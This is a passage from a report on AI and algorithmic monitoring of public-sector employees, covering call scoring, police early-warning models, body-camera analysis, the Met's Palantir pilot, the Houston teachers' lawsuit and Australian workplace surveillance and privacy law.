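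Private employers have adopted AI monitoring faster. Finance One, an Australian lender, replaced manual checks with software that reviews every call and flags some for follow-up. *Icana.AI CallCoach lifts Finance One compliance checks* (Bacudo, 2026), a trade press article about a vendor's product, reports that the software had analysed more than 300,000 calls by July 2026. Australian Retirement Trust, a pension fund, has piloted AI for call quality checks (iTnews, *Australian Retirement Trust pilots AI for call quality assurance checks*).

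### Would AI that reads whole conversations stop gaming?

A model that reads every transcript would make some gaming harder. Suppose a case worker cuts short 10 of her 500 calls in a month. If a checker listens to three calls at random, the chance of hearing at least one of the ten is about 6 percent. A language model would read all ten and could detect that the caller's question went unanswered. It could also identify calls that were long for a good reason.

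An agency could catch the shortcut in the ten-call example without AI, by using ordinary phone records to count how many people ring back within a week. However, this count would miss people who give up and never ring back.

Staff scored by an AI model would learn what raises their scores. If the model checks whether they acknowledged the caller's concern, they may say "I understand how frustrating that must be" on every call, even when the caller isn't frustrated. They may also say "so we've sorted that out for you today" before the caller has agreed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested whether language models that grade answers can be fooled by padding that repeats the same points in different words. Two of the three models rated the padded answer higher about nine times in ten, while the strongest, GPT-4, did so about one time in eleven.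 All three models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that better models are harder to fool this way. But the test didn't involve staff who had months to learn what raises their scores.

Call transcripts also don't show whether a case worker entered the right date afterwards, left clear notes for the next colleague or helped a new starter between calls. The multitask model predicts that staff will neglect these tasks more if the agency gives more weight to the call score. Managers may be tempted to do this because a score based on 500 calls looks much more reliable than one based on three, so better measurement of calls could make the neglect of other work worse.

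An agency could change the questions often and without warning, as Bevan and Hood's advice on unpredictability implies, so that staff can't rehearse the answers. This would reduce trust, because staff tend to have better attitudes to monitoring when they know what the employer records and why. As a compromise, the agency could publish the standards, such as accurate advice and a resolved problem, but vary the questions it uses to check whether staff meet them.

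The agency can also check the score against results it doesn't reward, such as corrected decisions, successful appeals and repeat calls. If empathy and resolution scores rise for six months while appeals and repeat calls stay level, staff have probably learned to raise their scores without improving the service. A supervisor may be able to hear how they do it by listening to a few of the highest-scoring calls.

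## What happens when an algorithm scores or flags an employee?

An agency that scores its staff can use the results to decide whom to retrain, investigate or dismiss. Some software flags individual employees for a manager's attention. If the misconduct it looks for is rare, most of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong, even when the software works well. Police forces have the most developed tools of this kind. A lawsuit by schoolteachers in Houston, Texas, shows what employees need to challenge a score.

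### How developers build a flagging model

Developers start with past cases. To find staff who look up tenants' files for private reasons, the imagined housing agency needs records of earlier investigations and their results. The developers then describe each employee with features, which are facts turned into numbers, such as how many files someone opened after 6 pm. A training program looks for combinations of features that were more common among the guilty, and the resulting model uses them to give each current employee a risk score. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the software flags everyone above it. Lowering the threshold catches more guilty employees but also flags more innocent ones.

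The model learns to flag people who resemble those the agency caught, who may not be typical of everyone who did wrong. If investigators used to check night-shift staff more often than others, working at night will raise a person's score.

The threshold may also depend largely on capacity rather than evidence. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) describes police systems that list only as many of the highest-risk officers as the department can help. A department with 50 counselling places would flag 50 officers, whether 10 or 200 were heading for trouble.

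### Why rare misconduct produces so many wrong flags

Suppose 300 of a department's 30,000 staff, or 1 percent, misuse files. A model that flags 80 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent would correctly flag 240 people and wrongly flag 1,485 of the 29,700 innocent staff. Only about 14 percent of the 1,725 flags would be right.

The case worker could easily be one of the 1,485. In the week her agency sent out a batch of eviction notices, she opened three times as many files as usual, some of them in the evening, which looks like snooping in the access records.

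A second check can help a lot. Suppose an investigator phones team leaders and reads the case notes, and this check also confirms 80 percent of guilty employees and 5 percent of innocent ones.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 300 | 29,700 | n/a |
| Flagged by the model | 240 | 1,485 | 14% |
| Still under suspicion after the second check | 192 | 74 | 72% |

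But the department now misses 108 guilty people instead of 60. The gain also depends on the investigator using different evidence from the model. If she looks at the same file logs and sees the same spike, she might confirm half of the innocent staff the model flagged, about 742 people, and only 21 percent of the people she confirms would be guilty.

The same model's flags would be right much more often if the problem were more common. If 10 percent of staff misused files, 64 percent of its flags would be right without any second check. So a vendor's accuracy figures mean little until the agency has some idea of how common the problem is among its own staff.

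Running the model more often produces more false flags. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent employees each month and its mistakes were independent, an innocent employee would have a 46 percent chance of at least one flag in a year. In practice the mistakes would probably fall on the same people repeatedly, because someone with unusual duties has unusual records every month.

### Early-warning models for police misconduct

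Many American police departments use early intervention systems, which flag officers at risk of misconduct so that a supervisor can step in with training or counselling. Most began with fixed rules rather than AI. For example, the system in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, flagged an officer after three uses of force in 90 days. It applied the same limits to officers on the midnight shift in a high-crime area as to those who patrolled the business district in the morning.

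In *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016) trained a model to replace those rules. The department, which had about 1,800 officers, supplied records of arrests, traffic stops, dispatches, training and internal investigations. The researchers turned these into 432 features, including how many calls involving suicide or young children an officer had attended. Their best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the officer.

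The model predicted who would have an "adverse event" in the following year. The term covered complaints that investigators upheld and uses of force they judged unjustified, but also avoidable car accidents and injuries. The researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

| | Fixed rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged officers who had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
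| Flagged officers who did not | 624 | 427 |
| Officers who had an adverse event without a flag | 40 | 35 |
| Share of flags that were right | 6% | 10% |

The trained model caught slightly more officers with far fewer wrong flags, but nine in ten of its flags were still wrong. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because a supervisor may have prevented an incident by stepping in after the old rules flagged the same officer. A shorter list was more accurate. *Aequitas* (2018), an audit of what appears to be a later version of the model, found that 28 of the 100 officers with the highest scores went on to have an adverse event.

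The audit also found a slight bias against female, divorced and African American officers, who were more likely to have an adverse event after the model had left them unflagged. If a flag leads to counselling, these officers were missing out on help, but if it leads to suspicion, the same bias would favour them. Judging whether such a model is fair therefore requires knowing how the department uses the flags.

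Carton and colleagues also tried to predict which dispatches would end badly. Only about one in 10,000 did, so they tested the model on an artificial sample in which one in ten had. Features of the dispatch, such as its priority and the officer's travel time, predicted nearly as well on their own as the full set of features. Without them, the model did no better than chance. An officer's score may therefore partly reflect which calls the department sends that officer to. The model that scored officers did include neighbourhood conditions, but such a model can adjust only for what the department records.

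The model's training records are a weakness. Investigators inside the department decided nearly all of the cases, and the strongest predictor of a future finding against an officer was a past finding. In Chicago, investigators uphold only about 3 percent of complaints, according to the journalist Schofield (2024). A model trained only on upheld complaints would have few examples, and one trained on all complaints would treat many unproven allegations as misconduct.

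*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), the study that Schofield describes, compares a simple statistical method with a trained model. Flagging the 10 percent of Chicago officers with the most complaints would have caught about 35 percent of later misconduct, three and a half times as much as picking officers at random. This method requires no AI, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the misconduct. The US Department of Justice and several foundations funded the research, including the charitable arm of Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police.

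A hit rate of one in ten may be acceptable if the other nine flagged officers get an extra conversation with a supervisor, since an officer the system misses might go on to hurt someone. Carton and colleagues intended the scores for training and support. The same list would be a poor basis for blocking promotions, but departments can start using it that way without changing the software.

### AI that reviews body-camera footage

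Early-warning models rely on records that someone has already written. Truleo, an American company, instead uses AI to analyse what officers say on their body cameras. According to Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023), the software alerts supervisors to swearing, insults and threats. Supervisors can also clip a good interaction and send the officer a compliment. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reported that 30 police agencies used the software, including New York's.

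The case for software that reviews body-camera footage starts from the weak evidence that cameras alone improve officers' behavior. Cameras can do so only if officers expect someone to look at the footage, and supervisors can watch very little of it.

Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led two randomised trials, one with police in Aurora, Colorado, and one with the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. Aurora, unlike Richland County, was under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform. According to *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), Aurora officers had significantly fewer interactions that fell below professional standards. Richland County officers had a greater number of highly professional interactions, such as those in which they explained a search before starting it. A Denver Post story carried by the Colorado Freedom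 of Information Coalition reported that swearing, insults and threats among 220 Aurora officers fell 57 percent over six months. By then the city had let its one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo lapse.

A third trial, in two small Arizona departments, was less encouraging. Researchers at Arizona State University, funded by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, randomly assigned officers to have their footage analysed or not for six months. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers in the Truleo group received more high ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department. Testing many outcomes raises the odds that one looks significant by chance, and when the researchers combined the two departments and corrected for this, some results no longer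 held.

In Arizona, Truleo itself produced the professionalism ratings, so officers could game them by avoiding the words that trigger an alert. Use of force and complaints are better measures because the software does not produce them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) identifies risks including mistaken flags that affect some groups more than others, and officers evading the system, most simply by switching off the camera.

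Police unions have objected mainly to secrecy. Seattle's police began using Truleo in 2021, and the union's president, Mike Solan, said that officers felt "spied on" and had not been told about it. By his account, reported by Open Vallejo (2023), the department ended the contract the same day he complained to the chief. He had learned of the software less than two weeks after a camera recorded an officer making light of a woman's death in a conversation with him. If one complaint can end a contract, a department may find it hard to use AI on anyone the union protects.

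The police in Vallejo, California, also dropped Truleo under union pressure. In an earlier story by Open Vallejo (2023), Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, said no other agency had ever cancelled, and that these two had failed to sit down with their unions and explain the benefits. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington raised a concern about the privacy of members of the public on the recordings, which consulting the union would not settle. The civil liberties evaluation in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* recommends independent tests of the claimed benefits and a democratic decision before any force adopts such a tool.

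### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to search its staff records for misconduct. The pilot began in late 2025 and uses Palantir's Foundry platform to combine data the force already held in separate systems. According to Feldman, a reporter for the radio station LBC, the data include sickness records, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints.

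It is unclear how much of this is AI. News reports describe Foundry as using AI, while the Metropolitan Police describes "automation" that flags warning signs and leaves the judgement to professional standards staff. Some checks need only simple matching, such as comparing the roster with door records to find an officer who claims to work in the office but rarely goes there. Spotting an "unusual" overtime pattern could take a trained model or just a list of the highest claims.

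In April 2026, the Met announced the results of a week-long operation. It had arrested two officers and suspended two more. It was assessing 98 for misconduct over abuse of the shift-rostering system, and had sent about 500 others "prevention notices". It was also assessing another 42, all senior officers, for breaking the rules on working from home. The force was investigating 12 officers for failing to declare that they were Freemasons, and had sent notices to 30 whose membership it suspected but could not corroborate.

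The Met's figures don't support Feldman's claim that hundreds of "rogue" officers were facing the sack. Most of those officers had received only a notice, and nobody had yet ruled on the 98. The force also didn't say how many people the software flagged and investigators then cleared, so outsiders can't work out how often the flags were right.

The operation did uncover serious misconduct. In October, the Met dismissed the head of its volunteer officers, who had used his work phone to copy intimate images of a woman, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*. Investigators used Palantir's Foundry software alongside "lawful business monitoring", the force's existing monitoring of work devices, so the case doesn't show what Foundry added.

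The Metropolitan Police Federation, the staff association for more than 30,000 officers, responded in its *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*. It had known that the force planned to upgrade its device monitoring but not that Palantir's AI was involved. The federation said that round-the-clock location tracking could extend to officers' homes, and that the force might use the data to question overtime or sick leave without context. It advised members to be "extremely cautious" about carrying work devices off duty and considered suing over the right to a private life. When the pilot became public in February, the national Police Federation had called it "automated suspicion", according to Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*. In May, the Met's deputy commissioner, Matt Jukes, told a London Assembly committee that officers were under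 no "additional surveillance in the workplace".

Internal Met documents support some of the federation's concerns. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) examined the force's data protection impact assessment, which covers about 90 data sources and more than 50,000 people. According to the assessment, the force was using data for purposes it had not originally specified and giving Palantir more than was strictly necessary. Handing over everything would be disproportionate, according to the same document, unless the force could show why it needed each category of data. As of 12 March, the assessment recorded that a basic version of the system was not yet ready to test. The Met announced its results only weeks later, which left little time to measure false positives.

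The mayor's policing office halted a planned £50 million contract with Palantir in May because the Met had not run a competitive enough tender. In June the office extended the pilot for 12 months while the force looked for a long-term supplier (Police Professional, *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot*, 2026). Palantir sued over the blocked contract and settled in the autumn. On 2 December, Palantir's UK chief executive told the London Assembly that the pilot on "integrity problems" was still running (Jaffer, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*, 2026).

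### The Houston teachers' secret score

The Met's officers can dispute a door record, but teachers in Houston could not check the score that threatened their jobs. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District, which runs the city's public schools, rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the private software company SAS. The model predated what most people now call AI. In some years, its scores counted for half of a teacher's appraisal.

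EVAAS compared the growth in a class's test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was. A score below −2 put a teacher in the bottom category, "well below" expectations. Suppose two teachers' classes each fell 3 points short of average growth. If the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.6, the teachers score −2.14 and −1.88, and only the first is in the bottom category.

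In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It told four teachers that its board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them over their scores. They and at least eight others resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any hearing. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and individual teachers sued the district.

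The union relied mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars a state from taking someone's property without "due process of law". Public school teachers with a contract have a property interest in their jobs. Under earlier court decisions, the employer must explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The teachers said they couldn't show errors because SAS kept its program and the data behind it secret, even from the district.

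In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial. The school district had not audited the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with more access to the code than any teacher had. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because that would mean paying to reanalyze the whole district and might change other teachers' results. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility", since a teacher could not be sure her own score was right unless everyone else's was.

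The judge relied on a 1982 case in which an appeal court found it unfair to dismiss air traffic controllers over drug tests, because the laboratory had destroyed the urine samples and the controllers could not have them tested again. The school district replied that the teachers had no right to a company's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that the remedy was to overturn the dismissal policy rather than make the company disclose its secrets.

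The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that EVAAS was too unreliable to judge teaching rationally, but the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of their own experts conceded that the scores were related to effectiveness. The court therefore found only that a public employer can't dismiss people on a score that nobody can check, not that the scores were wrong or that a public employer may never use an algorithm in a dismissal.

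The case settled before trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release by the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The settlement binds only Houston, and the due-process argument doesn't help most private employees because the amendment restricts governments.

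### What a fair contest requires

The main issue in the Houston ruling was access to the data. If the housing agency flags the case worker, she needs the log of files she opened, the dates, and the comparison that made her look unusual. She can then point out that the spike began the day after the eviction notices went out. If the score depends on how she compares with colleagues, she also needs their figures, with names removed, or an independent expert who can see them.

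A flagged employee also needs a reason she can answer. She can dispute "you opened 140 files on Tuesday, and 60 belonged to tenants outside your caseload", but not "your risk score is 87". Simple rules produce such reasons easily. A random forest with 432 features does not, though developers can estimate which features raised one person's score, as Carton and colleagues did for five officers. They planned to show departments the most important factors but not a "recipe" for avoiding a flag. An agency can withhold that recipe and still give full reasons to someone it has accused, because she only needs to know about her own case.

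The third requirement is **a person who can overturn the result**. That person needs time, authority and no stake in agreeing with the software. Houston's school district said that hearing officers could give the scores as much weight as they liked, but the judge did not believe it, partly because the district also rated its administrators on whether they got rid of enough low scorers. Time matters as much. Reviewing the 1,725 flags in the earlier example at two hours each would take 3,450 hours, or about two years' work for one person. A manager who has ten minutes for each will probably approve most of them. A later section covers the rules on human review that Australian lawmakers have proposed.

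If the reviewer clears the employee, the agency has to drop the case and correct the record. Carton and colleagues used past flags as inputs to their model because earlier warnings helped predict later trouble. In a system built that way, a wrong flag left on file can raise an innocent employee's next score and make another wrong flag more likely.

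## What may an Australian public employer lawfully monitor?

An Australian public employer may lawfully monitor most of what its staff do on work computers and in work vehicles if it tells them first. No national law covers workplace monitoring as a whole, so the rules depend on where the employee works and which government employs her. Most of the statutes were written before language models could analyse what employers record.

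### New South Wales

New South Wales' *Workplace Surveillance Act 2005* applies to public agencies as well as companies. It covers cameras, tracking devices, and software that monitors or records how someone uses a computer. An employer must give each employee written notice at least 14 days before monitoring starts, unless the employee agrees to a shorter period. New staff must get the notice before their first day if monitoring is already under way. The notice must state the kind of surveillance, how the employer will carry it out, when it will start, whether it will be continuous, and whether it has an end date.

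The employer must also keep cameras visible, put signs at the entrances and a notice on any vehicle it tracks. To monitor computers, it must have a policy and announce it in a way that makes it reasonable to assume staff understand it.

If the imagined housing agency were in Sydney, it could meet the notice rule with a one-line email: "From 1 March, software on every agency computer will record all use, continuously and with no end date." It would not have to explain why it wants the data or who will see it.

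Monitoring that breaks the notice rules counts as covert surveillance, which an employer may carry out only with a magistrate's authority. If an agency suspects a clerk of selling tenants' addresses, for example, it must swear to its grounds for suspicion, name the clerk if it can, and describe what else it has tried. The magistrate weighs the seriousness of the suspected offence and the intrusion on privacy, and can allow up to 30 days of secret monitoring. A supervisor appointed by the magistrate reviews the recordings, gives the agency only the parts relevant to unlawful activity, and within three months destroys anything not needed as evidence. The agency then reports back to the magistrate, who must make sure the clerk learns of the monitoring unless there is a good reason not to tell him.

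A magistrate can't authorise covert surveillance to check someone's performance. The suspected activity must also be an offence against state or federal law. So the agency couldn't secretly monitor a call-taker because it thinks she takes overlong breaks, or an official because his anonymous posts may breach a code of conduct.

Employers may not monitor change rooms, toilets or showers, even with a magistrate's authority. They also may not monitor off-duty staff, but they may monitor an employee's use of any computer or other equipment they provide, at any hour.

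The maximum fine for covert surveillance is 50 penalty units, or $5,500, and the Act provides no compensation. An employee or her union's secretary can start a prosecution. An employer may not use records from unauthorised covert surveillance to discipline ordinary staff, so a dispute over a dismissal can depend on whether the monitoring was covert. Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin* describes a case in which the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, accepted camera footage because it found implied agreement to the cameras.

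Police and prison staff have less protection. Law enforcement agencies, which include the state's prison service and its anti-corruption commission, may monitor without notice when another law gives them that function. They can also discipline their staff, even for poor performance, using records of covert surveillance that no magistrate authorised.

### The Australian Capital Territory

The Australian Capital Territory's *Workplace Privacy Act 2011* has the same structure but requires more of employers. It protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees. The notice must also state who will be under surveillance and what the employer may use the records for. The employer must consult staff about the monitoring, as a later section explains. The computer policy must state what the system logs and who can see the logs.

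An employer that uses a surveillance record to discipline or dismiss someone commits an offence unless its surveillance notice warned that it might. A housing agency in Canberra that announced call logging "to balance workloads" could not use the same logs to discipline a case worker. A careful employer would probably add the warning to its notice, but staff would then know from the start that discipline was possible.

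Workers can ask in writing to see surveillance records about themselves. If the employer refuses without one of the listed reasons, such as another person's privacy or the risk of prejudicing an investigation, it can't use those records against the worker. The Act's definition of a record includes a "report" of what surveillance found, which should cover a score that a model produced from logged data. The Act doesn't give workers a right to an explanation of the score.

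In the Australian Capital Territory, a court considering covert surveillance must ask whether the employer could get the information another way and whether the police should investigate instead. The person supervising the surveillance must be independent of the employer, which New South Wales does not require. The territory bans surveillance in prayer rooms, sick bays, first-aid rooms and rooms for parents. Work safety inspectors can enforce the Act, so an employee doesn't have to bring a case herself.

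### Victoria and the other states

Victoria's *Surveillance Devices Act 1999* is a general law about bugging and hidden cameras that also applies at work. Employers need consent to record private conversations or private activities, or to track a person's location. Consent can be implied, for example when someone keeps driving a vehicle they know has a tracker. An activity doesn't count as private if the people involved should expect others to see it, so a camera over an open-plan office is usually lawful.

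The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), a federal advisory body, explains in *Uniform workplace surveillance laws* that Victoria's only surveillance rule written specifically for workplaces bans cameras and listening devices in toilets, washrooms, change rooms and lactation rooms. The state's restriction on computer monitoring binds only law enforcement officers. Neither rule therefore applies to a Victorian department that logs its staff's keystrokes, though the department does have duties under privacy law.

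The other states have no workplace surveillance Act. *Surveillance laws and laws affecting photography* (ALRC, 2014) found that their general surveillance laws differed greatly in the devices they covered and the uses they allowed. Western Australia's *Surveillance Devices Act 1998* covers listening, optical and tracking devices but not computer monitoring. South Australia's Act also covers computer monitoring, but it requires consent only from whoever owns or controls the computer, which at work is the employer. Queensland and Tasmania mainly restrict the recording of private conversations.

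| | Notice to staff | Covert monitoring | Places off limits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 14 days, in writing | Magistrate's authority, for suspected offences only | Toilets, change rooms, showers | Employee, union or government can start a prosecution |
| ACT | 14 days, in writing, with purposes | Court authority, for suspected offences only | The same, plus prayer, parent, sick and first-aid rooms | Inspectors, prosecution, and limits on using the records |
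| Victoria | No general duty, but consent for private conversations, private activities and tracking | No workplace scheme | Toilets, washrooms, change rooms, lactation rooms | Prosecution |
| Western Australia, South Australia, Northern Territory | No general duty, but similar consent rules | No workplace scheme | No workplace list | Prosecution |
| Queensland, Tasmania | No general duty | No workplace scheme | No workplace list | Prosecution for unlawful recording |

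Phone calls usually fall under different laws. The New South Wales Act excludes listening devices, and federal law bans recording a call in transit without the knowledge of the person speaking. Call centres comply by announcing that they record calls. Once a call is lawfully recorded, these laws do little to limit whether a supervisor listens to three calls a month or a model grades all 500.

### Privacy duties that private employers escape

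Public employers must also follow privacy law when they handle staff records. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, explains in *Your employee record* that the Privacy Act 1988 covers the employee records of federal agencies but exempts private companies when they handle a record in a way that directly relates to the employment relationship. Current and former staff of federal agencies can ask to see their records. A bank can therefore use the exemption to withhold a call-taker's quality scores from her, while Services Australia needs a legal ground to refuse.

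The exemption covers the employer but not its suppliers. Under OAIC guidance, a contractor that collects employee records from an employer must comply with the Act, including its rules on notice. A software company that grades calls for a bank may therefore have duties to the bank's staff that the bank itself doesn't have.

Federal agencies must follow the 13 Australian Privacy Principles in the Privacy Act. An agency may collect personal information only if it is reasonably necessary for the agency's functions or directly related to them, and only by lawful and fair means. It must tell people why it collects the information, take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and correct errors. It generally can't use the information for a new purpose unless the person consents or would reasonably expect a related use.

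These principles apply to what an agency infers as well as what it records, because the Act defines personal information to include opinions about a person, true or not. The regulator's guidance on AI treats inferring personal information as a way of collecting it. If a federal agency's model labelled an official "hostile to the minister", the agency would probably have collected information about her political opinions. The Act classes that as sensitive information, along with health and union membership, and an agency normally needs consent to collect it. This consent requirement is the strongest rule in force against the kind of monitoring American officials feared in 2025.

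State agencies follow state privacy laws. New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland, Tasmania and both mainland territories have long had privacy legislation for the public sector. Western Australia passed its first such Act only in 2024, and South Australia relies on a cabinet instruction. The New South Wales Act has an important gap because it excludes opinions about a person's "suitability for appointment or employment as a public sector official". A model's low rating of the case worker's performance might fall within that exclusion, although a tribunal could read the phrase more narrowly.

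From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and other organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decision-making, according to Mondaq. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, including those a person approves after software has done much of the work. An agency that dismissed staff based on a model's flags would probably have to mention this in its privacy policy, though only in general terms.

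Private-sector employees may eventually gain similar rights. Harris, writing for the rostering company RosterElf, notes that the federal government has agreed in principle to narrow or remove the exemption. The first round of reforms did not change it, according to the Victorian inquiry's report.

### Do state surveillance laws bind federal agencies?

Federal and state call centres in Sydney may operate under different surveillance laws. The New South Wales Act binds the federal government only as far as the constitution allows the state parliament to do so. In 1997 the High Court held that a state tenancy law bound the Defence Housing Authority, a federal body that had rented a house. The court reasoned that states could regulate activities the federal government chose to carry on, but could not restrict the government's basic legal capacities.

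Requiring a department to give 14 days' notice before it logs staff computer use looks more like regulating an activity. But the state Act exempts anything done under the authority of a federal law, and a department could argue that it monitors staff under the Public Service Act. No court appears to have settled the question. A cautious federal agency in Sydney would give the notice anyway, since doing so takes almost no effort.

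In Canberra, federal agencies have a much stronger argument that territory law does not apply to them. The Australian Capital Territory's surveillance Act lists local, state and territory governments among the employers it covers, but not the federal government. A federal statute also provides that the territory's laws do not bind the federal government unless regulations make an exception. More than a third of federal public servants work in the territory, so the country's most protective surveillance Act probably does not protect the largest group of public employees there.

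### Griffiths v Rose

In 2009 a senior official in the federal Department of Resources, Energy and Tourism, Mr Griffiths, viewed pornography on a departmental laptop. He did this at home, on his own internet connection, on eight days, seven of which fell on weekends. The material was legal, nobody else saw it and nobody complained. In *Griffiths v Rose* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia decided whether the department could dismiss him for it.

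The laptop ran Spector360, a program that logged keywords, copied emails and messages, and took a screenshot every 30 seconds. When the laptop next connected to the department's network, the program sent everything to a server that three security officers could access. A routine audit on 2 July found that Griffiths had searched for a word on the department's list, "knockers". The officers then looked at the screenshots, some of which showed him deleting his browsing history. The program used a word list and people judged the images, so no AI was involved.

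One official, Ms Rose, found that Griffiths had breached the public service's code of conduct and dismissed him. An internal review reversed the dismissal but kept the finding of breach. A second official, Mr Pettifer, then also chose to dismiss him. Griffiths asked the court to overturn both the finding and the penalty.

#### Lawful direction

The code obliges public servants to obey any "lawful and reasonable direction". The department's policy banned staff from using its technology to view pornography. Griffiths argued that the policy did not cover a laptop used at home and that his private viewing was none of the department's business. Justice Perram disagreed because the department owned the laptop and could decide what staff did with it. The department also had a legitimate reason to worry that the images might reappear at work, for instance during a presentation. Griffiths himself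 had given this worry as his reason for deleting his browsing history.

#### Notice and privacy

The Privacy Act at the time barred agencies from collecting personal information by "unfair" means. Griffiths argued that photographing his screen at home was unfair. The judge relied on the department's policy, which warned that it might monitor all use of its systems, and on a document Griffiths had signed recording that he understood the policy. Deleting his history suggested that he expected some monitoring, and in the judge's view he had merely "underestimated the intensity of the monitoring".

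Griffiths also relied on the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The judge assumed the treaty was relevant but found no breach, because it prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference and the department had told Griffiths what it would do. The judge cited a Scottish decision that monitoring an employer's telephone did not breach the equivalent European right when the user had been warned.

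Justice Perram did not approve everything Spector360 collected. The department allowed staff some personal use, including online banking, but had not warned them that the program might record their bank details. He found it hard to see what interest the department had in those details, and thought collecting them might well breach privacy. He also left open whether Spector360 was a disproportionate invasion of privacy overall, reasoning that a more limited system would presumably have caught Griffiths too.

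#### The dismissal

The judge upheld the decision with little enthusiasm, saying that dismissing someone only for viewing lawful material at home would have come "very close" to being so unreasonable that a court could set it aside. But Pettifer had concluded that the viewing alone did not justify dismissal. He chose dismissal because he believed that Griffiths had tried to hide what he did and then given false explanations. The court could not replace that decision merely because it was harsh. Griffiths was still suspended on full pay at the time of the hearing, because dismissing an official of his rank also required a certificate from the Public Service Commissioner.

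The case remains a useful guide for federal agencies, but a single judge decided it, and the current privacy principles replaced the old ones in 2014. The judge relied heavily on a clear warning, a clear ban and a screenshot that showed the banned conduct, so an agency missing any of these would have a weaker argument that its monitoring was lawful.

### The 2025 right to sue

*Griffiths v Rose* left open whether Australian law gave people a general right to sue for invasion of privacy. Parliament created one in 2024, and it took effect on 10 June 2025. The new claim is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages.

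A person can sue someone who intrudes on her seclusion, for example by watching or recording her private activities, or misuses information about her. She must show that she could reasonably expect privacy in the circumstances, that the invasion was serious, and that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. The public interest in protecting her privacy must also outweigh any competing public interest. She doesn't have to prove financial loss. Consent and legal authority are defences.

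The tort could help against the most intrusive monitoring. A company that recorded ten hours of household sound a day, as Safetrac reportedly did, would have to argue that a worker's family had no reasonable expectation of privacy at home, or that they had consented. The employee-records exemption would not help the company, because it applies to the privacy principles, not the tort.

Unlike companies, federal agencies and state and territory authorities are exempt from the tort when they invade privacy in good faith while performing their functions. Courts will have to decide whether monitoring staff counts as performing a function. If it does, a public servant whose employer records her kitchen may be unable to sue unless she can show bad faith, while a bank employee could sue without showing it. The public servant could still complain under privacy law, which the bank employee could not.

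### If AI had read the screenshots

A laptop that takes a screenshot every 30 seconds produces 900 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. A department with 1,000 laptops would collect 900,000 a day, which would take one person 250 hours to view at one second each. Spector360 had a keyword list partly because nobody could look at every screenshot, but a model that reads images could process them all.

An agency that used a model only to find pornography would probably succeed on the court's reasoning. The warning and the ban would be the same, and the model would look for what the department had told staff it would look for. The model could even be less intrusive than a keyword list, which flags an employee who is shopping for door knockers and leads a security officer to open her screenshots. A good model could recognise that her shopping was harmless and not flag it.

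The result would probably change if the department asked the model for a general profile of each employee. From the same images, a model could work out who was applying for other jobs, ordering medicine for depression, reading a union's website or getting into debt. The department had warned Griffiths that it would check compliance with its policy, and none of these activities would breach it. The judge's doubts about bank details would apply with more force, because the department would be gathering private information deliberately rather than capturing it by accident in a screenshot. Under the current principles, the department would also need consent to collect most of the health and union information.

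A model's output would also be weaker evidence. The screenshots showed Griffiths typing the search and deleting the history, which left little room to argue about what had happened. If a model had reported a "92 percent likelihood of misconduct", Pettifer would have had no sound basis for deciding that Griffiths' explanation was false. An agency could solve this by using the model's output to decide when to look at the images, and relying only on the images as evidence.

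The court's reliance on notice remains a weakness. An agency could rewrite its policy to warn staff that AI may analyse everything on their screens for any purpose connected with their employment. Most staff would sign it because they need a laptop to do their jobs. The principles would still require the collection to relate to the agency's functions, but a court that followed *Griffiths v Rose* closely might give the signature great weight.

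### What the rules leave out

The surveillance Acts were written for devices that record people, and they mostly require employers to disclose the recording. The table compares what these Acts and the federal Privacy Act require when an employer turns recordings into a score.

| The employer must... | New South Wales surveillance Act | ACT surveillance Act | Privacy Act (federal agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
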